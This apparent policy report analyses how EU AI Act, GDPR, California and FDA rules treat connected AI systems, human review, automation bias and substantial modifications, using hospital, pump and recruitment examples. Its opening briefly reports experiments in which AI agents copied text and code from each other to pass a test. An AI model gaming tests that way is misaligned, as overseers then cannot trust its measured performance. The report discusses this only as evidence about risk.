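None of these experiments involved a pump, a power line or a patient. The agents copied text and code, which helped them pass a test, whereas pump controllers don't copy each other. Physical systems also have buffers, such as a water tower that can supply a town for several hours after the pumps stop. But some physical systems can fail much faster than the agents did. A disturbance can cross a power grid in seconds. Vaid's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of a blackout, or of an error in the hospital's four systems.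 They are better evidence that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate what it will do in a team.

### Who would analyse the combination?

One answer is to assess connected systems together, for instance with the method that Rismani and colleagues adapted to AI. This method also traces each possible harm to the people who could reduce it. In the hospital, several organisations each hold part of the necessary knowledge.

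| | Knows | Probably doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of A | What the update changes | Which other systems use the score |
| Vendor of C | Which scores C was tested with | That A has changed |
| Hospital | Which systems it has connected | How each system works inside |

The European Commission's draft rule against splitting up a product does not solve this, because the hospital's systems are already high-risk. The rule also doesn't specify who the provider of the combined system would be. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on this and points out that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about changes.

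The hospital is the obvious party to make responsible, because it connected the systems. But it would need technical documents that the vendors may regard as trade secrets, and a small hospital might disconnect the systems instead. B would then lose the information about which patients need extra caution, which could be more dangerous than the occasional bad update. Making A's vendor responsible would be no easier, since it would have to study every hospital that uses its score. If the hospital and the vendors shared responsibility, each could wait for the others to act.

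Courts can settle some of this after an accident. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the legal scholar Lior to map everyone connected to an AI accident as a network and hold liable whoever imposed a disproportionate risk on the victim. That might compensate a patient, but the hospital still wouldn't know who should do the analysis before the update.

Dividing the work according to what each party knows would be more practical. A's vendor would announce the update and supply the new version for testing. The hospital would run both versions on the records of its last 1,000 patients and count how many change risk group. If three do, it could install the update, but if eighty do, it would wait until the vendors of B and C had checked their systems with the new scores. Article 72 of the Act already offers some support for this, because it requires providers to monitor interactions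 with other AI systems after the sale, where relevant.

The analysis would be manageable if the parties examined only real connections. Four systems form six possible pairs, but the hospital has only three links: A to B, A to C, and C to D. Twenty systems would form 190 possible pairs, and a hospital would probably connect a small fraction of them.

This division of work requires someone to have a list of the connections. AI agents can start to use each other's output without anyone planning it, as they did with the message board. Article 25 makes a company responsible when it changes a system's purpose, but Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. In such a case, the company that runs the agents' shared platform may be the only one able to see the connections, and it may have built none of the agents.

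## Does having a human involved raise or lower the need for analysis?

Some rules require less analysis when a person makes or reviews the decision, because that person may catch the system's mistakes. For example, a nurse who notices a racing pulse can save a patient whom a hospital's AI systems have wrongly rated as low-risk. Other rules require more analysis when a person's mistake could do serious harm, as when a nurse causes an overdose by typing a patient's weight into a pump in pounds instead of kilograms.

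### When human review reduces the duties

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system meets one of the conditions in Article 6(3), such as doing preparatory work or improving something a person has already finished.

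For preparatory work, the Commission looks at how close the task is to the final human decision. A program that recommends a decision is too close, even if an official is free to reject the recommendation. A program that improves finished work must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected. For example, it may make a refusal letter clearer but may not turn the refusal into an approval.

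The exception for programs that detect decision patterns mentions "proper human review". Suppose a program flags a grade of 9 out of 20 because the teacher usually gave similar essays 13. Under the draft, the program should explain the discrepancy, and the reviewer should reconsider what the original grade was based on, which in practice means rereading the essay. If the provider intends teachers to change grades because of the flag alone, the exception does not apply.

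Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions such as explicit consent, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The article still applies if human review is only a formality, because data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

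Article 22 doesn't require an impact assessment. Whether a project needs one usually depends on how many of nine criteria it meets, and human review can change that number. If the review is genuine, the project might no longer meet the criterion on automated decisions. The logistics company would still need an assessment, because it meets at least two of the other criteria.

In California, human review can decide whether a business needs an assessment at all. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) explains that businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks before they start any of six kinds of high-risk processing. One of the six is using technology to make significant decisions about people, such as hiring decisions, without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which a human reviewer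 must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the agency's replies to public comments, adds that analysing the output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, but that the reviewer does not have to examine all existing information.

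Suppose the logistics company receives 400 applications, and a recruiter carefully reads only the 50 that the applicant-ranking program put at the top. The recruiter has reviewed everyone invited to an interview, but the company arguably rejected the other 350 applicants without human involvement, so it would need a risk assessment.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" checks overall results. Only a person in the loop clearly meets California's test, because the other two don't review most decisions.

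### When people can cause the harm

Under the AI Act, human error and foreseeable misuse mostly add work to an analysis that is already mandatory. Human error plays a larger role at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where it helps determine how much evidence the maker of a medical device should submit before selling it.

A hypothetical infusion pump gives a patient a drug to raise their blood pressure. An AI system reads the patient's blood pressure and suggests a flow rate, and a nurse accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. People could cause harm in at least four ways.

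| Human fault | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error | The nurse enters a 70 kg patient's weight as 154, the figure in pounds | The pump calculates 2.2 times the correct dose |
| Misconfiguration | A technician loads the adult settings on a children's ward | The upper dose limit is too high for a child |
| Wrong override | The nurse rejects a correct suggestion to slow the drug | The patient's blood pressure rises dangerously |
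| Foreseeable misuse | Busy nurses accept suggestions unread to clear a reminder from the screen | A wrong suggestion takes effect |

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by the agency's staff, explains the approach the agency has used since 1 August 2026. The approach centres on *critical tasks*, which are tasks that "would or could cause serious harm" to the patient or the user if performed incorrectly or not at all. Entering the weight is a critical task even if nurses almost never get it wrong, because the definition depends on the harm, not on how often the mistake happens.

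The maker lists every user task in a *use-related risk analysis*. For each one, it records the possible errors, the harm and its severity, the measures that control the risk, and how it has tested them. It then works through up to four questions:

1. Is this a change to an existing device, or a new device with much the same user interface as one the maker already sells? If not, the maker goes straight to question 3.
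2. Does anything change in the user interface, the intended users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labelling? If not, the device is in Category 1.
3. Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the device is in Category 2.
4. Should the maker submit test data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards? If not, the device is in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3.

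Category 1 requires only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 also requires a detailed rationale and a summary of known problems. Category 3 requires the full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the results of validation tests on the final design.

The next table applies these questions to the pump. The reservoir example comes from the FDA, and the algorithm update is modeled on the FDA's example of software that detects lesions in the gut.

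| Device | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely new AI-guided pump | 3 | Critical tasks, a complex interface and a type of device with known use errors |
| Existing pump that starts to show AI suggestions | 3 | Judging a suggestion is a new critical task |
| Existing pump with a larger reservoir | 2 | The labelling changes, but no critical task does |
| AI-guided pump with an updated algorithm and the same screen | 1 | Nothing changes in the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling |

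The last row shows a weakness. Suppose the old algorithm's rare mistakes were obvious, such as suggesting ten times the normal rate, while the new one makes fewer mistakes but is off by 40%, which looks plausible. The nurse would find these errors much harder to catch, even though the screen looks the same. A careful maker would change the training and so answer yes to the second question, but a less careful one could stop at Category 1. The FDA looks at more than human factors in its review, so it might still notice the problem in the algorithm's test results.

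Accepting a bad suggestion can count as the nurse's error as well as the pump's. FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must also be actually or potentially harmful, and not caused by device failure alone. A nurse who accepts a dangerous suggestion fits this definition if the manufacturer expected nurses to catch it. A manufacturer that relies on nurses to catch such suggestions has therefore created a critical task, and should test whether nurses can perform it.

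In the 2022 draft, any critical task in a new device led to Category 3. *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, a page on the consultancy site humanfactors.ca, explains that the final version added the fourth question, which gives makers another chance to argue that they need not submit test data. A simple blood lancet, for instance, has critical tasks but belongs in Category 2 because similar lancets have been on the market for years.

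The fourth question has no formula; FDA staff describe it as a judgement of all the evidence, with each factor's weight depending on the device. They also declined to define a "complex" interface, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) predicts some disagreement between the agency and manufacturers, and reports from experience that FDA reviewers expect to see test results. A maker of an AI-guided pump would probably be unwise to argue for Category 2.

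The category determines only what the manufacturer should send to the FDA. It does not lower the standard for the manufacturer's own testing, and manufacturers must manage their devices' risks in every category. The FDA's approach therefore resembles the railway rule, whose criteria mainly determine how much of the work an outsider checks.

### How much error does a reviewer remove?

Rules that reduce duties when a human reviews an AI system's output are based on the assumption that reviewers catch errors. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 1% of all cases remain wrong (0.05 × 0.2). If the reviewer catches only 30% of them, 3.5% of all cases remain wrong (0.05 × 0.7).

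Reviewers can also overrule the system when it is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should measure the catching of errors together with the ability to leave correct output alone. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

remaining errors = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

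| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Cases still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |

In the fourth row, the reviewer raises the error rate slightly above the system's own 5%. In the last row, a reviewer who catches most errors still more than doubles the error rate, because the system is right 99% of the time and the reviewer has many more chances to change a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. As a system improves, its reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it.

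The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but mistakes often differ in severity. If the pump's errors could kill and a wrong override would usually cause only a short delay, the nurse in the last row would still be worth having. The two kinds of mistake are more alike for job applicants, since either can deny a qualified person an interview.

### What experiments have found

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants used AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Designers can reduce the effort. If a nurse can accept a pump's suggestion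 with one tap but needs six to change it, more wrong suggestions will probably go uncorrected.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first made an identification on their own, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, so the rate at which one group of reviewers catches AI errors may not hold for another.

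Neither of these seemingly low rates measures the share of AI errors that a reviewer would miss in practice. The participants had already given their own answer, but a recruiter who opens a ranked list may have no earlier opinion to compare it with. The experiment also left out errors of omission, such as a nurse failing to act because the pump gave no warning.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, discusses a similar measure, the number of cases in which wrong AI output overturns a correct first judgement. It finds no agreement in earlier research on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and suggests that the difficulty of verifying the output may also matter. The extra time the California regulator expects reviewers to have may therefore not be enough. For example, a nurse with ten minutes to spare still can't check a pump's suggested dose if the pump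 doesn't show which readings it used.

Explanations can make people less likely to catch an AI system's errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

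Older research also shows that reliance can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Reviewers can also come to rely on a system more. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss research on organisations where a good safety record leads to complacency and daily practice slowly departs from the written procedure. A recruiter who reads every CV in January might be reading only the top twenty by June, and a test of reviewers at launch would not reveal this.

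### Should human review ever lower a system's class?

California's regulator heard both sides of this argument when it narrowed its definition of the technology its rules cover in 2025. An earlier version included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, while the final one includes only technology that replaces or substantially replaces them. Critics said a company could now escape the rules with minimal human involvement, and some said businesses had done this under New York City's hiring law. Some wanted the rules to cover any system that assists a decision. Others would have accepted the narrower definition if it had explicitly required reviewers to have enough time and resources.

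The regulator replied that its three requirements already prevent sham review, and that a business that misclassifies itself breaks the law. The rules do say this, but to enforce them an inspector would have to find out what a reviewer did with each output. A recruiter who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so they are unlikely to analyze them properly. If the recruiter handles 40 a day, only a test could show whether they reviewed them properly.

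Timing is another argument against giving credit for human review. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies a system before selling it, but the quality of the review depends on the customer's staff. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. A provider that relies on "proper human review" to get an exemption has no duty under Article 14 to help the reviewer resist that bias, which makes the problem slightly worse.

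Businesses replied that a broad definition would cover ordinary tools, including decades-old software that tracks safety figures or works out who qualifies for a routine bonus. One commenter asked the regulator to exempt the search terms that recruiters use to narrow down applicants. Another argued that the definition should not cover decisions based solely on a calculator. The regulator refused both requests because even a simple tool can replace human judgement in a significant decision. For example, a keyword search that rejects everyone who wrote "lorry" instead of "truck" can exclude as many people as a sophisticated ranking program.

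The strength of the businesses' objection depends on what else limits the law. California's definition starts with any technology that processes personal information and uses computation. Without the test of human involvement, a spreadsheet that helps a manager compare three applicants could require a risk assessment. The EU's AI Act already excludes simple software, covers only listed uses and exempts narrow procedural tasks. An interview scheduler is not high-risk under the Act whether or not anyone checks the schedule, so the EU can largely ignore the quality of human review without regulating trivial tools.

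If review were ignored completely, though, a company would get no legal benefit from employing good reviewers and might stop paying for them. One solution would be to give credit only for review that a company has tested. It could mix 100 known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many they catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. If they caught 80 of the errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%.

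Such a test would be part of a full risk analysis, so it makes little sense as a way to avoid one. It would be more useful after the first analysis, when a regulator could let a company with good results repeat the analysis less often, as long as the company kept testing its reviewers.

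## Which changes to a system require a new analysis?

The provider of a high-risk AI system must keep its risk analysis up to date throughout the system's life, but the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a *substantial modification*, as defined in Article 3(23), to a system already on the market or in service.

### The test in three steps

The definition comes down to three questions:

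1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial and the test ends here.
2. Does the change affect compliance with the requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight or accuracy? If so, it is substantial.
3. Does the change modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed? If so, it is substantial even if nobody has touched the software.

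A change that gets three noes is routine.

The second question is the hardest, because the Act does not explain when a change "affects" compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. The preamble also covers more changes than the definition does, since it includes any change that "may affect" compliance. That would include almost every unplanned retraining, because nobody can rule out an effect before testing. The definition requires an actual effect, and a court would normally give it priority over the preamble. Under the definition, though, the provider has to run tests to find out whether it needs a new assessment, and those tests make up much of the assessment.

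The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider can reuse some of its earlier work. Schnurr explains that the EU's general guidance on product rules does not require a maker to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the change does not affect.

How much of the old evidence a provider can reuse depends on the change. If the provider of a recruitment program adds a video function, its evidence that the program keeps proper logs is probably still valid. If it retrains the model, few of the old accuracy results are safe to reuse, because retraining can change any applicant's rank.

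### Where the test comes from

That general guidance is the Commission's *Blue Guide* of 2022, a non-binding handbook for all kinds of products. It treats a changed product as a new one if three conditions hold together:

- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
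- Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

The AI Act keeps most of this but makes a new purpose sufficient by itself to require a new assessment. Under the *Blue Guide*, a new purpose triggers one only if it also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a provider can't avoid a new assessment by arguing that the new use is no more dangerous than the old one.

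Other EU laws define the same term differently. The table also includes "significant change", the AI Act's term for changes to systems that were on the market before its rules applied.

| Rule | What makes a change count | Is a new purpose enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *Blue Guide* | An unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type, plus a new hazard or a higher risk | No |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose | Yes |
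| Machinery Regulation | An unforeseen change that affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects compliance with cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 111(2) | A "significant" change in an older system's design | Unclear |

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Its definition of "substantial modification" closely resembles the AI Act's, but its preamble is closer to the *Blue Guide*. According to the text on SpringLex, a site that reproduces EU laws, a software update counts if it changes the purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the initial risk assessment, changes the nature of the hazard, or raises the level of cybersecurity risk. The update counts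 only if the updated version is made available on the market.

The same update can therefore be a substantial modification under one law but not under another. Suppose a manufacturer issues an update that lets customers connect a forklift with AI braking to the internet, so that managers can see where it is. The connection gives attackers a new way in, which suggests a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Machinery Regulation, the update would be substantial only if it affected safety, for example by allowing an intruder to disable the brakes.

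The AI Act's rule on substantial modification would not apply directly to the forklift, because the forklift's AI requirements will come from machinery law. The Commission has to carry a list of the Act's provisions over into that law, but the list does not include the rules on substantial modification. A forklift maker will therefore probably have to use the definition in machinery law, under which a new purpose does not by itself count as a substantial modification.

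### Systems sold before the rules apply

A substantial modification requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, while a significant change under Article 111(2) brings an older system under the high-risk rules for the first time. The older system has no conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of foreseen changes to compare the new change with.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), whether a product that a company keeps selling must meet new rules depends on when the first unit of its type and model went on the market. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment program in October 2027, before the rules for such programs apply on 2 December 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2031 without meeting them. But if the vendor significantly changes the design in March 2028, it must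 comply in full.

The Act does not specify how large a change must be to count as "significant". The preamble to the original Act treats the concept as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification and mentions changes of purpose as well as design, but Article 111(2) mentions only design. A vendor that began marketing an unchanged older program for employee promotion decisions could therefore argue that the rules still don't cover it, although the preamble suggests that they should.

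The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to change old programs. Suppose a vendor discovers in 2028 that its program ranks people with employment gaps too low. Redesigning the scoring could fix the fault, but it might also bring the whole program under the Act. A small correction would probably not count as a significant change, and guidance confirming this would remove at least some of the incentive to leave the fault in place.

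### One recruitment system, six changes

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants. The vendor assessed the program only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, with attendance records and performance reviews that the vendor never used for training or validation. The department also adds a function that analyses applicants' video recordings and recommends whether each applicant fits the job.

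Schnurr considers these changes likely to be substantial if the initial assessment did not cover them, then describes four changes that are more ambiguous. The table's third column gives the more probable answer for each change considered on its own.

| Change | Who makes it | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating employees for promotion | Retailer | Yes, because this is a separate use on the Act's list and involves untested data |
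| Analysing applicants' videos | Retailer | Yes, because the old tests do not cover the new function |
| Ranking applicants for every job at the company | Retailer | Disputed, probably yes for very different jobs |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Disputed, depends on the results |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off | Retailer | Disputed, probably not within limits that the vendor tested |
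| Replacing the underlying AI model with a newer version | Vendor | Disputed, probably yes unless the vendor planned for it |

**More job types.** Ranking applicants for accounting jobs is still recruitment, so it falls under the same entry on the Act's list. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use", and the vendor specified entry-level retail jobs. A profile that identifies good cashiers is little help in identifying good accountants. It might work well for shelf stackers, though, and a new assessment for them would be hard to justify. Schnurr asks for guidance on how large an expansion has to be to require a new assessment.

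**Retraining** on new data of the same kind can shift results between groups. Suppose the vendor has applied the earlier two-point limit to the difference in how often equally qualified applicants with and without an employment gap reach the top 50. Before retraining, 30% of those without a gap and 29% of those with one reach it. Afterwards, the rates are 33% and 28%. The program now finds more of the qualified applicants overall, but the five-point difference exceeds the limit, so the retraining has affected compliance. If the new rates had been 32% and 31%, the retailer could reasonably have called the change routine.

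**Weights and cut-offs.** The retailer changes only settings that the vendor provides, which is good evidence that the vendor expected customers to change them, but not that it assessed every combination. If the vendor tested cut-off scores between 60 and 80, a retailer that chooses 65 probably does not need a new analysis. A retailer that chooses 20, or doubles the weight of uninterrupted employment, may have created a system that nobody has assessed.

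**A new underlying model.** In Schnurr's example, replacing the model significantly affects the program's accuracy. Even when accuracy rises on average, it can fall for one group, as the retraining example shows. This weakens an argument the vendor could make, that an improvement does not affect compliance because the program already met the requirements and now meets them by a wider margin. Replacing the model also seems at least as important as changing the operating system, which the preamble gives as an example.

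The vendor's existing tests are useful for three of the disputed changes (retraining, new settings and a new model) because the program still does the same job after each. They can't show that the video function is safe, since they contain no videos, or that the program ranks accountants well.

### When the customer becomes the provider

In five of the six cases the retailer makes the change. activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a reproduction of the legal text, lists the circumstances in which a customer or other third party takes on a provider's duties. One is making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk. Another is putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, even without changing it.

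If the promotion feature is a substantial modification, the retailer has to carry out the risk analysis, write the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment. It also needs a quality management system, which can cost far more than the assessment if the retailer has to set one up from scratch. The vendor is no longer the provider of the retailer's version, but it remains responsible for the unmodified program it sells to others.

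The retailer can't do this work alone, because it did not build the program. The vendor already had to cooperate under the original Act, and the July 2026 amendments spell out what that includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

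The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

A vendor does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. That exception makes sense for the seller of an office assistant, but it fits the recruitment program badly because the program was high-risk from the start. The program's vendor would probably have to help the retailer even if its contract forbade modifications.

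Schnurr identifies several gaps in these rules. The Act does not seem to require a customer to tell the vendor about a modification, so the vendor may not know that it has a duty to help. It is also unclear how the duty to share information fits with trade secrets. A separate rule requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on the help they will give, and it has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. The seller of the office assistant might therefore be exempt from the duty to help after a modification but still need a written agreement with the provider.

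After retraining the program, the retailer needs the vendor's tests to find out whether the change was substantial, but Article 25 requires the vendor to provide them only if it was. The retailer receives instructions for use with some information about accuracy, but these may not be enough for it to repeat the tests. The retailer would be sensible to settle access to the tests in the purchase contract.

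Because of these costs, many customers would probably ask the vendor to make the change. That may be the best outcome, since the vendor knows the program and can spread the cost of an assessment over several customers. Responsibility is less clear if the retailer hires an outside contractor to add the video function. Article 25 applies to whoever "makes" the modification, which could mean the retailer or the contractor. The law firm Linklaters reports that, under the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the duties fall on the party "making or commissioning the change". The Commission could adopt the same wording for the AI Act, which would at least stop a retailer from passing its duties to a small contractor that can't fulfil them.

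### Is it still the same system?

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act raises a question similar to the Ship of Theseus puzzle, which asks whether a ship is still the same one after its owners replace every plank. If a substantial modification produces a "new" system, regulators need some account of when a system remains the same.

According to Ferrario, a system remains the same between two dates only if three things stay the same. The first is its function, meaning what it is designed to do. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements it has to meet in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The third is its "trustworthiness level", a single measure of how well it meets those requirements at a given time.

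Ferrario applies this to a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out and mainly affects older people, so the hospital's patients no longer resemble the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of the form "if this patient were ten years older, they would have received high priority". Meanwhile, the hospital's data engineers make their own changes, which the provider does not oversee.

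Clinicians then notice that the explanations for different patients are too similar to be useful in conversations with families. The provider insists that the system is the same and points to its stable accuracy, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

Ferrario agrees with the clinicians, unless the provider had planned the changes and the measured level can absorb the drop in accuracy. The first reason is that the fairness constraints and explanations changed the profile. The second is that the retraining probably reflected a fall in the level, but this fits the case poorly because accuracy remained stable in the original description. The first reason is enough to support Ferrario's conclusion.

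The three legal questions lead to much the same place without a theory of identity:

1. The provider may have planned for retraining, but nothing suggests that it planned the new explanations or the engineers' changes.
2. The fairness constraints change which patients get priority, and useless explanations make it harder for staff to oversee the system. Both probably affect compliance.
3. The purpose is still to sort emergency patients.

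The second answer makes the changes substantial. This suggests that the rule depends less on a theory of identity than Ferrario claims. A regulator can apply Article 3(23) without first deciding whether the system is still the same one. It asks about compliance and purpose, and depending on the answers, the system then counts as new in law, where "new" could simply mean "in need of another assessment".

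Ferrario's framework is more useful as a guide to what a provider should write down before the sale. If nobody has recorded how good a system's explanations were supposed to be, clinicians and providers can argue indefinitely about whether it has changed "substantially". Ferrario recommends a precise, testable description of the intended purpose, along with published measures and thresholds for each requirement. Ferrario presents the framework as an aid to audits rather than a validated procedure.

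The single trustworthiness level is the weakest part of Ferrario's proposal. It is meant to avoid reassessments over tiny changes, which separate limits for every requirement could trigger. The level would have a few broad steps, such as high, medium and low, and only a move between steps would raise the question of reassessment. But a combined measure can hide a serious failure, as Canada's points system does. In an invented example, the level is the average of three scores out of 100, and 85 or more counts as high.

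| | Accuracy | Safety | Explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 90 | 90 | 84 | 88 |
| After the updates | 94 | 92 | 72 | 86 |

The system stays at the high level even though its explanations have become much worse. The Act's requirements apply separately, so better accuracy can't make up for inadequate human oversight. Under Ferrario's definition, a rise from medium to high is also a change of identity, so a provider would have to repeat the assessment because its system had improved.

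Ferrario points out that the Act has no criterion for when two copies of a stand-alone high-risk system count as the same. Authorities therefore lack a clear basis for deciding whether a fault in one copy requires action on the others. The provider sold the triage system to twelve institutions. If its own update caused the bad explanations, all twelve may have the fault, but if engineers at one hospital caused them, the other eleven may be fine. A record of every version and local change would give authorities much of the information they need, and it would also show whether the hospital has become the provider of its own copy.

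### Proposed criteria and lists

Schnurr proposes that the Commission treat a change as likely to affect compliance in three situations:

- It adds a function that creates new risks or increases existing ones.
- It significantly affects how well the system does its job.
- It significantly affects other required qualities, such as fairness, robustness or how easily people can interpret the results.

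The word "significantly" would settle the dispute about small effects in the provider's favour. It would also require a way to measure significance. Schnurr suggests quantitative thresholds where they are feasible and do not favour a particular technology. The two-point limit in the retraining example is one possible threshold.

Schnurr also sorts changes by where they happen. The examples in the last column are invented.

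| Place of the change | Schnurr's examples | In the retailer's program |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Training on different data, adding a new type of data | Training on applications from another country |
| The system around it | New tools or data sources, revised standing instructions to the model | Letting the program search for applicants online |
| Safeguards | Changed filters or safety thresholds | Removing a filter that hides applicants' ages |
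| Organisation | Changed human oversight or responsibility for monitoring | Having recruiters read 20 CVs instead of all of them |

The last row could be the most contentious. If recruiters stop reading most CVs, applicants lose a safeguard even though the software has not changed. The retailer may then fall short of the Act's requirement for effective human oversight, but it could argue that new office routines are not a "change to an AI system". If the vendor's instructions made full review a condition of use, an authority could answer that the retailer had altered the system's intended purpose.

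Schnurr's third suggestion is to list changes that usually count as substantial and changes that usually do not. EU guidance on medical device software already gives such examples, with a decision flowchart. Lists would help engineers, who often have to decide within days whether an update can go out. They work well for a new video function or a redesigned menu, but less well for retraining, because the same procedure can make a program more or less fair. An entry such as "retraining on similar data is routine" would need the condition that the program still passes its original tests.

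Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a test for modified general-purpose models that combines the computing power used with the risks that the change creates or increases.

Schnurr warns that a broad reading of "substantial" could discourage companies from improving their systems. This is a fair concern, particularly for security fixes and corrections of bias. Companies that would benefit from a narrow reading, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE says that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Ferrario has the opposite worry, that companies will exploit vague rules to avoid reassessment. A provider that decides for itself whether an update is routine saves money by deciding that it is, so the guidelines should at least require the provider to record the test results that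 support its decision.

The Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 96* page shows that this duty has no deadline, whereas guidelines on combining the Act with product laws are due by 1 August 2027. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. The guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June, and the Commission does not appear to have published them as of early December.

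The European Commission has finished the equivalent work for the Cyber Resilience Act. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026 that explains "substantial modification", among other topics, and contains 67 practical examples. AI providers can borrow its method, but a list of security risks won't help them decide how much a ranking may shift between groups of applicants. They need to decide that before they complete their initial conformity assessments, in which they have to describe the changes they foresee.

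## Can changes be cleared in advance, and do small changes add up?

Providers can avoid many repeat assessments by describing future changes in the first one. This helps with AI systems that need frequent updates, but a vague description could cover almost any change. Even with a precise description, a system can slowly get worse if each version only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

### What the AI Act exempts

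Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after it goes on sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble adds that the provider must also have assessed them at that time. Schnurr points out that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Suppose the applicant-ranking program adjusts its scoring every night in response to recruiters' feedback. If one recruiter's biased feedback pushed the scores beyond those limits, the exemption would no longer apply.

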